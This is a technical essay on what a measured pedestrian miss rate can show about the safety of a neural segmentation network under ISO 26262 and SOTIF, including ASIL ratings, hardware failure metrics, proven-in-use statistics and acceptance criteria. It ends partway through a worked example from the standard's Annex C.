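# What a Measured Miss Rate Can Certify for a Neural Segmentation Network under ISO 26262 and SOTIF

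## Segmentation networks, hazards and the two standards

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. A segmenter is a neural network that performs this task. In a car with driver assistance or automated driving, the segmenter labels the camera image, and the software that steers and brakes uses those labels. *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Transformer for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (Nazir, Inti et al., 2025) lists lane detection, drivable area estimation and road user classification among the uses of semantic segmentation. If the segmenter fails to label a pedestrian, the car may drive on as though the pedestrian were not there.

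Two international standards address these dangers. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from functions that work as built but are not good enough. A manufacturer who wants to put a segmenter on the road must argue that it is acceptably safe. The most obvious way is to test the network on many pedestrians, measure the share it misses, and show that this share is small enough.

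### From image to label map

Most segmenters have two parts, an encoder and a decoder, as *Backbone Matters* (Rassekh, 2026) describes in its comparison of 52 such networks on street scenes. The encoder condenses the image into features, which are numerical summaries of what each patch contains. The decoder expands the features back to the image's full resolution. The last layer, called softmax, gives every pixel one score per class. Each pixel's scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so engineers read them as probabilities.

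A rule then picks one class for each pixel, usually the one with the highest score. Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian's coat gets 0.45 for road, 0.40 for person and 0.15 for all other classes together. The rule labels the pixel "road", and the map does not include the 0.40 for person.

Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, point out that persons occupy few pixels even in pictures with several people, and that this scarcity in the training data is one reason why networks overlook them. They propose an alternative rule that divides each score by how common the class is before comparing. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) compares this rule with the highest-score rule. The two agree on most pixels and differ mainly at the borders between classes, where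 the highest-score rule favors the frequent class and the alternative favors the rare one. The alternative therefore enlarges persons on the map. It can also cause false alarms, because a tiny score is enough to select a class wherever that class hardly ever occurs. A segmenter's miss rate therefore depends partly on which rule engineers apply to the network's scores.

Neighbouring pixels with the same label form a region, and the planner, the software that decides on braking and steering, receives these regions. As *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) notes, semantic segmentation does not separate individuals of the same class, so two people walking shoulder to shoulder form a single region.

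### Training, and why nobody can list the failures

Engineers do not write rules for what a person looks like. They collect images, pay people to mark the correct class of every pixel, and let an optimisation program adjust the network until its scores fit those labels. At each step the program runs a small batch of images through the network (eight in Rassekh's experiments), compares scores with labels, and shifts the network's adjustable numbers, the weights, slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy

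L = −(1/N) · Σ log ŷ

where N is the number of pixels, ŷ is the score that the network gave to the correct class at a pixel, and the sum runs over all pixels. A score of 1 for the correct class adds nothing, and a score near 0 adds a great deal.

Because L is an average over pixels, small objects have little effect on it. Each frame of the driving videos that Rassekh used has 1280 by 720 pixels, or about 920,000. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills 1,000 of them. If the network gives "person" a score of 0.01 on all 1,000, the pedestrian disappears from the map, yet L for that image rises by only 0.005. L would rise by the same amount if the score for the correct class fell from 0.90 to just under 0.896 on every pixel. Engineers can give rare classes more weight, which Rassekh names as a next step, but a low L does not guarantee that a particular pedestrian is on the map.

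Labelling also takes a long time. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that labelling and checking each of 5,000 images in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, took more than an hour and a half on average. A camera that takes 10 frames per second produces 5,000 images in a little over eight minutes.

A reviewer can often work out from the written instructions of conventional software which inputs will cause trouble. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms, stresses that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component. It traces the component's errors to several origins: the best function that the chosen type of network can express may still differ from the right one, the training images are only a sample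 of the world, and the optimisation may stop at a solution that is not the best available. Knowing these origins does not let a reviewer identify which images the network will segment wrongly.

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch, 2020) explains why the gap is so hard to close. Engineers use a learned network because nobody can specify how every possible pedestrian appears in pixel values, but this also means they have no specification to check for exceptions. People describe a difficult scene by its meaning, such as dusk, rain or someone half hidden by a van. The network computes on pixel values, and a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual at that level. Willers and colleagues conclude that finding a network's weaknesses is difficult and sometimes infeasible, which hampers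 standard methods such as fault tree analysis, where engineers trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. Engineers also can't rely on meeting all the rare critical scenes by chance, because that would take a practically impossible number of driving hours.

The remaining approach is to search for weaknesses once the network exists. With labelled images, it is easy to collect the ones with high error. The hard part, according to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), is to find groups of images on which the network performs poorly and which share a feature that a person can name. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, automated such a search on unlabelled street scenes. They cut out every patch that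 a segmenter had labelled "person", used a second, general-purpose model to check whether a person was really there, and grouped the errors by content. The method found coherent groups of errors, but all of them were false alarms. In their example of the opposite error, the segmenter labels a person as a fire hydrant. That leaves no "person" patch to cut out, so the search misses the kind of failure that can lead to a collision.

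### Harm, hazard, risk and the safety case

The automotive standards give some everyday words narrow meanings, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out. Harm is physical injury to people, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safe car still carries some risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the given context by society's moral standards.

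*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a collision with a pedestrian to explain how a hazard leads to harm. Such a collision is possible wherever cars drive, and the hazard is latent. It becomes a hazardous event when the car behaves dangerously near a pedestrian, for instance by not slowing down. Harm follows if nobody averts the collision. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the car behaves dangerously, how much time it spends in situations where that behaviour matters, and how often someone can still control the event.

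Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it, because they cannot foresee every scenario on open roads and because an overly cautious car would no longer provide mobility. A segmenter that labelled every pixel "person" would have a miss rate of zero but would keep the car from ever moving.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the designers intend the system to work in, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. A miss rate measured on dry summer days is weak evidence of the miss rate for a car whose ODD includes winter nights. Koopman and Widen add that with no human driver to judge the conditions, some part of the system has to keep the car inside its ODD, or respond safely when conditions change without warning.

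A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A measured miss rate would be one piece of that evidence, but the manufacturer would still have to argue how it relates to injuries.

### What each standard covers

The first edition of ISO 26262, the older of the two standards, was *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), which applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition (2018) added trucks, buses and motorcycles. The standard covers malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems, including software. The cause may be a random hardware fault, such as a failed memory cell, or a systematic fault, such as a programming error, which recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Each safety requirement has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), graded from A to D, which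 sets how strictly engineers must treat it. The 2011 edition expressly excluded "nominal performance", meaning how well an intact system does its job. ISO deleted that sentence in 2018, but the scope still names only malfunctioning behaviour, and Koopman and Widen see an implicit assumption in the approach that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO is revising the standard, and the vocabulary part was at working-draft stage in March 2026.

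ISO 21448 addresses the cases where that assumption fails. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022. It covers functional insufficiencies, where a system's specification or technical performance is not good enough although nothing is broken. It applies where safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms giving a correct picture of the surroundings, from simple driver assistance (level 1) to full automation (level 5). It excludes cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. A triggering condition is a specific condition, such as low sun, that sets off a dangerous reaction by the system. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites an example from the standard in which detection algorithms ignore a person on a skateboard because they move faster than the pedestrians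 in the training data.

ISO 26262 covers a memory fault that corrupts a stored weight in a segmentation network, as well as a programming error that swaps the labels "person" and "road". ISO 21448 covers the case where the intact network labels a pedestrian "road" in low sun. ISO assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448, and Willers and colleagues also place a missed object there. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but separates the two because they call for different measures.

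### An illustrative car

A simple case makes the argument from a miss rate concrete. All its figures are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Setting | Town driving at up to 50 km/h |
| Sensor | One camera, 10 frames per second |
| Reaction | The car brakes when a region labelled "person" lies in its path |
| Tolerable rate for this hazard | 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour |
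| Encounters that require braking | 1 per hour |
| Missed encounters that end in injury | 1 in 10 |

The frame rate of 10 per second is plausible for a demanding network. Nazir and colleagues, at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Braunschweig, sped one up from 1.4 to 16.5 frames per second on Cityscapes images. At 10 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres between frames. An encounter is one continuous meeting with a person for whom the car has to brake or steer. It usually lasts many frames, and in three seconds the segmenter receives 30 images of the same pedestrian.

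A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one injury in ten million hours of driving, which a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would accumulate in 100 days. The rate serves as an acceptance criterion, the limit on residual risk that SOTIF requires, and it covers only this hazard. Needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision, would need its own limit. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 contains no explicit requirement to quantify the net risk of the whole system, so a car could meet every separate limit without anyone having checked the combined risk.

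The last two inputs are links in the chain from hazard to harm. One encounter per hour is how often the car is in a situation where a miss matters. The figure of one injury in ten missed encounters allows for pedestrians who jump aside and cars that happen to pass behind them. The manufacturer proposes to measure the remaining link, the share of encounters that the segmenter misses. If the other figures hold, multiplying them by this share gives an expected number of injuries per hour, which the manufacturer can compare with 10⁻⁷.

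The multiplication is easy, but its result is meaningful only if a "miss" in the test corresponds to a failure that could make the car hit someone, the test contains enough encounters to support a claim that the share of misses is very small, and the roads customers drive on resemble those in the recordings. Can a measured miss rate show that this network is safe enough?

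## How ISO 26262 treats a network that misses things

Under ISO 26262, engineers start from a dangerous behaviour of the whole car and trace it back to the parts that could cause it. Each safety requirement they derive gets an ASIL, and the standard gives hourly failure rates for some ASILs. If those rates applied to a segmenter, a manufacturer could look up the permitted miss rate in a table.

### From a missed pedestrian to an ASIL

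The work begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Analysts describe the function, list the ways it could malfunction, and pair each malfunction with driving situations where it could hurt someone. For the illustrative car, one such pair is a failure to brake while a person is in its path on a town street at 50 km/h. The analysts rate each pair on three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out:

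- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability of being in the situation) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. For ratings of 1 and above, the result is the same as adding the digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM, for "quality management", which means the company's normal quality process is enough. A team might rate the failure to brake for a person as follows.

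| Car and setting | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Town, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Motorway, attentive driver | S3 | E1 | C2 | QM |

Another team could defend different ratings, especially for controllability, where much depends on how attentive the driver really is.

The analysts derive a safety goal from the hazardous event, for example that the car shall brake for any person in its path. The goal carries the ASIL, as do the more detailed requirements that engineers derive from it for the camera, computer and software. In the driverless car, the requirement that the segmenter report people is therefore ASIL D.

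None of the three ratings estimates how often the function fails. Exposure is the probability of encountering the situation, and the analysts assume that the failure happens there. The ASIL then determines how rigorous and independent the development and assurance work must be, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains.

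### Failure rates for the hardware

*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (ISO, 2018) sets numerical limits on random hardware faults in the computer that runs the segmenter. These faults occur unpredictably but follow a probability distribution.

| Limit | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
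| Random hardware failures that violate the safety goal, per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal through one fault alone:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ₁ / λ)

Here λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and λ₁ is the part caused by single faults that no safety mechanism catches. Suppose the computer's parts fail at a combined rate of 1,000 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Error-checking memory and similar mechanisms catch most of these faults, but faults at a rate of 5 FIT go uncaught and can stop the car from braking. The metric is then 99.5%, and the rate of dangerous failures, ignoring pairs of faults, is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both satisfy ASIL D. If the uncaught rate were 20 FIT, the metric would be 98% and the rate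 of dangerous failures 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the design would meet neither limit.

Latent faults do no harm until a second fault occurs. If the memory checker breaks and nobody notices, the car drives normally until a memory cell also fails. The latent-fault metric is the share of the remaining failure rate, λ − λ₁, that does not come from latent faults.

Even for hardware, these limits are flexible. ISO notes that the hourly values have no "absolute significance" and are meant for comparing a new design with existing ones. Engineers may derive a target from a similar, well-trusted design instead of using the table, and a team that misses the target may still argue that it has achieved the safety goal. The failure rates used in the calculation often come from industry handbooks, which ISO regards as conservative. An hourly rate of 10⁻⁸ is thus a benchmark for electronic parts and is not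 based on the number of injuries that society accepts.

### Prescribed methods for the software

Only a change to the design, the production process or the documentation removes a systematic fault. Delseny and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 addresses both random and systematic errors in hardware design, but only systematic ones in software design. Software does not wear out, so an error in the code, such as a swapped label, is present from the start.

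ISO 26262 therefore prescribes methods for software instead of failure rates, and developers do not have to measure the risk that remains after using those methods. Part 6 contains tables of techniques for designing, checking and testing programs, and the ASIL determines how strongly ISO recommends each one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the underlying principle that developers who work with adequate rigour reduce the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level.

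Salay and Czarnecki checked whether each requirement in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, including its 83 methods, still works for machine learning. They considered two problems separately, an incomplete specification and an implementation that people cannot read like code. For each, they calculated the share of verification and testing methods that would still apply, giving more weight to methods that ISO recommends more strongly. Without a complete specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods do, because people cannot inspect the weights for mistakes. A segmenter has both problems, and neither calculation covers that combination.

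In an earlier count, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to a trained model. One of them is the rule against using a variable name twice. Fault injection carries over well, since engineers can break connections or change weights at random and observe the effect. Many tests that only compare inputs with outputs also carry over. In workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reached the harsher conclusion that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The counts suggest that this is too sweeping, although they also treat the methods as more alike than they are. Losing code inspection, one of the main ways of finding a systematic fault before it hurts someone, matters much more than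 losing a naming rule.

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers use machine learning only where conventional programming cannot do the job. For example, a requirement to detect obstacles within 10 metres is precise enough to program with radar or lidar (a laser scanner), but a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres is not. Where a network is necessary, they propose that developers write down whatever partial rules they can, such as the rule that a pedestrian is still a pedestrian when the image shifts by one pixel, and specify the training and test data as carefully as they would a program.

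Their reading of the testing requirement matters most for a miss rate. Part 6 requires tests to demonstrate that a software unit achieves its specified functionality, so every failed test case is serious at any ASIL and someone must assess it. Suppose a segmenter misses 50 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test. A hardware engineer could accept a very low failure rate because random hardware faults are unavoidable. Under Part 6, each of the 50 misses is an open defect, and reporting them as a 0.5% miss rate does not resolve any. A programmer could correct the faulty lines in conventional code and rerun the test, but retraining the network might fix 30 of the misses and create 20 new ones.

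Salay and Czarnecki write that a network's maximum acceptable error rate should follow from the safety requirements and their ASIL. But Part 6 of ISO 26262 contains no such rate.

### Repeatable misses and random images

A trained segmentation network with fixed weights gives the same labels for the same pixels every time. If it labels a man with an umbrella as road in one image, it will do so whenever it receives that image, in every car with the same weights. Its misses look like random failures because engineers routinely report them as percentages, but the randomness is in which images the network receives.

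A formula separates the two:

p = Σ P(x) · m(x)

The sum runs over all possible images x of a pedestrian. P(x) is the probability that the car encounters image x, and m(x) is 1 if the network misses the pedestrian in it and 0 if not. The network's weights determine m(x), while the roads, weather and people determine P(x). The miss rate p, counted here per image, therefore depends on both the network and the driving environment.

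*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies this idea to an emergency braking system. It defines the network's probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong responses to randomly drawn images, while acknowledging that the network is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images. In the paper's fault tree, each missed image counts as a random failure with a constant probability. This model is legitimate if the images behave like independent draws, but 30 consecutive frames of the same pedestrian are not independent.

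Specialists disagree about whether such a probability belongs in a safety argument. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, insist that "software does not fail, only physical systems can fail", so a failure rate makes sense only for software running on hardware. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further, calling it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures and adding that the attempt does not help engineers find the design problems behind systematic failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues instead that developers should set a target for systematic faults and test against it, since techniques exist for estimating how often such faults become active. It reasons that these faults add to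 the overall failure rate whether or not a standard sets a target for them, and that a component that learned from data very probably still contains some.

The formula for p supports the case for measurement, because the probability is well defined once someone has specified the driving environment. But the objection about design problems still holds, because a network's misses may always fall on the same people, whereas random memory faults are spread by chance over cars and occasions. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the segmenter overlooks nearly everyone in a wheelchair, and the average alone would not reveal it.

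### Why an ASIL has no miss rate

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the integrity levels of several industries, including the ASILs, next to failure rates per hour, as part of an argument about testing AI. The driverless version of the illustrative car has an ASIL D requirement, for which the table gives 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The car has one encounter per hour, so reading the ASILs as failure rates would allow the segmenter to miss one encounter in 100 million.

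The calculation uses a figure that ISO chose for electronic parts and limited to random hardware failures. It also does not work at the lower grades, because ASIL B and ASIL C share the same hourly figure although ISO demands different rigour for them, and ASIL A has no figure.

More fundamentally, an engineer can't derive an allowable miss rate from the ASIL alone, because it combines how often a situation arises with how severe and controllable the hazard is. A life-threatening hazard gets ASIL B if the situation is common and simple to control (S3, E4, C1), and also if it is rare and nearly impossible to control (S3, E2, C3). Suppose the common situation arises once an hour and the rare one once in 1,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would then allow the segmenter to miss one encounter in ten million in the common situation and one in 10,000 in the rare one.

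IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO adapted ISO 26262, avoids part of this difficulty by giving rarely used functions a target per use instead of per hour. ISO 26262 has no separate category for such functions, as the chip maker Analog Devices notes in *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, so a manufacturer who wants a permitted miss rate per encounter has to derive it from the accident rate, the number of encounters and the chance that a miss leads to injury.

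### The "proven in use" exception

ISO 26262 does set a numerical limit that covers systematic failures in one case. Part 8 allows a manufacturer to reuse a component without the full development process if its service record is good enough. According to Analog Devices, the calculation used to assess that record covers random and systematic failures together. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limit on observed incidents as 1 FIT (10⁻⁹ per hour) for ASIL D and 10 FIT for ASIL C. The ASIL D limit is ten times stricter than the one for random hardware failures.

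The service time needed to support such a claim is

t = T · χ² / 2

where T is the mean time between failures that the manufacturer wants to demonstrate. The value χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the number of failures observed and the required confidence, which ISO sets at 70%. With no failures it is 2.41. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 12 million hours without a failure, and 10⁻⁹ takes 1.2 billion. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, collects 36.5 million hours a year and would need 33 years. A single incident would roughly double the requirement.

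A large fleet could reach such totals, but only if the network stayed the same. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that the software binary and the processor chip must be completely identical, which prevents developers from improving a model by retraining it. Retraining changes m(x), and the hours collected beforehand are evidence about the old m(x). Salay and colleagues warn that even a slightly different training set can lead to a very different network, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments. If the manufacturer retrained every six months, the fleet would collect about 18 million hours on each version, 1.5% of the total needed for ASIL D.

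A new ODD changes P(x) instead. Suppose a segmenter misses 1 pedestrian in 100 at night and 1 in 10,000 by day. If a tenth of the encounters happen at night, it misses about 0.11% overall. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a region where half the encounters happen at night, the same network misses about 0.5%. ISO (2012) includes a change analysis in its example of a proven-in-use argument, and for a segmenter that analysis would have to cover everything about the new streets that affects the images. The χ² formula can't account for the change because it assumes a constant failure rate.

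The service record may also leave out misses. Analog Devices lists unreported minor failures and failures hidden by other parts of the system among the weaknesses of arguments based on service records. If a driver brakes in time or a pedestrian jumps aside, nobody may learn that the segmenter missed the pedestrian. A car could therefore accumulate hours without a recorded incident even if its segmenter regularly missed people.

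### What the standard can establish for a segmenter

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that functional safety standards such as ISO 26262 handle faults in the execution of the network, not weaknesses in what it learned. Controlling execution faults still matters for a miss rate, because a rate measured in the laboratory holds on the road only if the car runs the network that engineers tested. Hardware analysis can show that a corrupted weight is likely to be detected. Reviews and tests of the surrounding code can show that the camera driver delivers images in the right format, that the labels reach the planner in time, and that nobody has swapped "person" and "road". The standard also requires developers to manage changes and versions and to check their software tools, which helps ensure that the weights in the car are the approved ones. A manufacturer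 can do all of this for a segmenter that misses one pedestrian in ten, because none of these measures limits how often a correctly executed network misses people.

The ASIL can even lead engineers to overlook such a segmenter. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, argue that engineers often exempt QM parts from further safety analysis, and that this is a mistake for AI-based perception. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, the car offers the function, and the driver accepts. The analysts rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, and they regard the driver as responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. Yet the car may leave its lane and hit another vehicle without any malfunction. SOTIF requires engineers to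 examine the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both rated above zero, however rare the situation.

Abbaspour and colleagues assume for their example that this risk exceeds the acceptable limit, so the example doesn't show how often QM parts cause harm, only that a QM rating is no evidence that a part is harmless. The pedestrian on the motorway in the table of ratings above is also rated QM because the situation is rare and a driver is present, even though the missed person may die.

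### The third edition

ISO is revising the whole series. Work on Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, began in October 2024, and the part has a new title, "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL Solutions expected publication no earlier than 2027 and named artificial intelligence among the topics. The drafts were still at an early stage in March 2026, so the content may change considerably.

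The drafts give little reason to expect a permitted miss rate. The scope of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes "nominal performance", and the new draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, on production and operation, keeps that exclusion. ISO has also published a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both ISO 26262 and SOTIF. When a fault-free segmenter overlooks a pedestrian, the limit on acceptable risk has to come from SOTIF.

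## How SOTIF sets and tests a limit on residual risk

Suppose the driverless version of the illustrative car heads west on a clear evening while a woman crosses the street ahead. Glare from the low sun washes out her outline, and the intact segmenter labels her "road". The SOTIF standard (ISO, 2022) describes such an accident as a chain of causes and has a term for each one.

### From low sun to an injured pedestrian

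The chain starts with one of two kinds of functional insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, here a network whose scores for "person" drop sharply in glare. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the engineers specified, for example when the ODD includes evening driving but no rule covers a blinded camera.

Either weakness has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. Here the condition is low sun behind a pedestrian, and the result is a wrong label map. The car has only one camera, so nothing corrects the map, and the car keeps its speed. This is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, and it creates a hazard. Because the pedestrian is in the car's path, the hazard becomes a hazardous event, and she is hurt unless someone averts the collision.

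Human error can enter this chain at two points. A driver who switches the system on outside its ODD may set off the hazardous behaviour, so ISO treats that mistake as a potential triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep can no longer correct the segmenter when it misses someone, but does not cause the miss.

Engineers can also break the chain at several points. The 2019 version of the standard includes an example in which the afternoon sun blinds a car's camera, and the car keeps driving with restricted functions, using radar and other sensors. The illustrative car has no radar, but its makers could retrain the network on glare, have the car detect glare and slow down, or exclude low sun from the ODD.

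### Known and unknown scenarios

The SOTIF standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The 2019 version calls these groups Areas 1 to 4.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: pedestrians in low sun, once tests have revealed the weakness | Area 1: pedestrians on a dry road at noon |
| Unknown | Area 3: a weakness nobody has discovered yet | Area 4: odd scenes that the car would handle well |

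At the start of development, areas 2 and 3 may be too large. Discovering a weakness moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, but this alone does not improve safety. Engineers then move the scenario to area 1 by improving the function or restricting its use. They can test area 2 directly, but for area 3 they need an argument that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough. ISO also asks them to shrink area 3 as far as an acceptable effort allows.

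For a segmenter, known scenarios are hard to separate from unknown ones. A test may show that the network missed a woman in one recording, but the engineers may still not know whether the triggering condition was the sun, her pale coat or the poster behind her.

The choice of test data determines which areas a miss rate covers. If engineers sample encounters at random from real driving, the miss rate per encounter includes failures from both areas 2 and 3, because the sampling does not depend on which scenarios are already known. If they test on a catalogue of scenes they already consider difficult, the miss rate covers only area 2. However, a random sample of 10,000 encounters will probably contain no example of a scenario that arises once in 100,000.

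### From hazard identification to release

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's nine activities. For the illustrative car, they would run as follows.

1. **Specification and design.** Engineers describe the function, its ODD, its sensors and their known limits.
2. **Hazards.** They identify hazardous behaviour of the whole car, such as failing to brake for a person. They can drop a behaviour if each hazard it causes is either controllable in general or harmless. For the rest, they set acceptance criteria.
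3. **Causes.** They search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, such as low sun.
4. **Modifications.** If the risk is too high, they improve or restrict the function and return to the first step.
5. **Test strategy.** They choose test methods and targets and justify both.
6. **Known scenarios.** They test the segmenter, the planner and the complete car in the hazardous scenarios they have found.
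7. **Unknown scenarios.** They look for new ones, for instance by exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests.
8. **Release.** They review the evidence, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and recommend for or against release.
9. **Operation.** They monitor cars on the road and check whether the risk estimate made at release was right.

The third step includes a test that requires more than an average miss rate. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) quotes two requirements for accepting the car's response to triggering conditions. The remaining risk must be below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may lead to "an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A segmenter that misses nearly all wheelchair users could meet the first requirement, because they are a small share of pedestrians, and still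 fail the second.

Little of this is strictly binding. Clauses 5 to 13, which cover the nine activities, are normative, but Putze and colleagues found that the word "shall", which marks a requirement, appears only in each clause's short statement of objectives. The rest of each clause is guidance, as are the four annexes, which contain the worked examples and formulas. For the 2019 version, ISO stated that a company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them.

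Putze and colleagues also point out that the clauses on hazards, causes and test strategy allow a purely qualitative evaluation of risk. A manufacturer can therefore comply without measuring a miss rate, and the standard gives no permitted value for those that do measure it. This vagueness matters more where regulators rely on the standard, as in the German approval rules for driverless vehicles.

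### Acceptance criteria and their rationales

An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. ISO gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value used to argue that the criterion is met, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. Only the target depends on the test method, and one criterion may need several targets. For the illustrative car, whose criterion is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, a set number of test encounters without a miss would be a validation target.

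The standard names four rationales for choosing a criterion.

| Rationale | Where the limit comes from | Applied to missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB or GAME, from the French) | Accident statistics, or limits already accepted for similar systems | No more injuries than with comparable cars |
| Positive risk balance | A comparison of harm prevented with harm caused | Fewer injuries with the system than without it |
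| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The cost and feasibility of further improvement | Add a radar unless the cost is out of proportion to the injuries avoided |
| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | The lowest natural death rate of any age group | No noticeable rise in anyone's yearly risk of death |

These rationales can lead to different verdicts on the same car. ISO explained in 2019 that a company may apply "at least as good" to the total risk, so one hazard may increase if others fall enough. A driverless car could then qualify despite hitting more pedestrians than human drivers do, because it causes fewer collisions between cars. The condition about specific road users guards against shifting risk from people in cars to pedestrians in this way, but it is only guidance.

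A positive risk balance requires an estimate of how much harm the system will prevent, and before release that estimate is a forecast. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) sets no fixed numerical limit, and the limit it implies tightens as technology gets cheaper. A car that meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour would still fail under ALARP if an inexpensive radar could halve its injury rate.

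MEM comes from railway engineering, where the usual limit for one technical system is 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. Converting it to a limit per driving hour requires the size of the fleet. For example, if 100,000 cars each drive an hour a day in a city of one million people, a rate of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour means about 3.7 injuries a year, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per resident. That satisfies MEM even if every injury is fatal. With a million cars, the figure per resident is ten times higher, and the same segmenter could exceed the limit.

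ISO also accepts qualitative criteria, and companies may use other rationales. The only alternative Betschinske and colleagues know of is called "effectively no fleet incidents".

### The Annex C example: braking for nothing

Annex C of the standard gives an example of turning a criterion into a driving distance. In the example, an emergency braking system brakes when there is no obstacle, and the car behind may hit the braking car or passengers may fall. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation step by step.

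The benchmark is the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Needless braking must be no more frequent than those collisions. The average distance between them is

B = M / A

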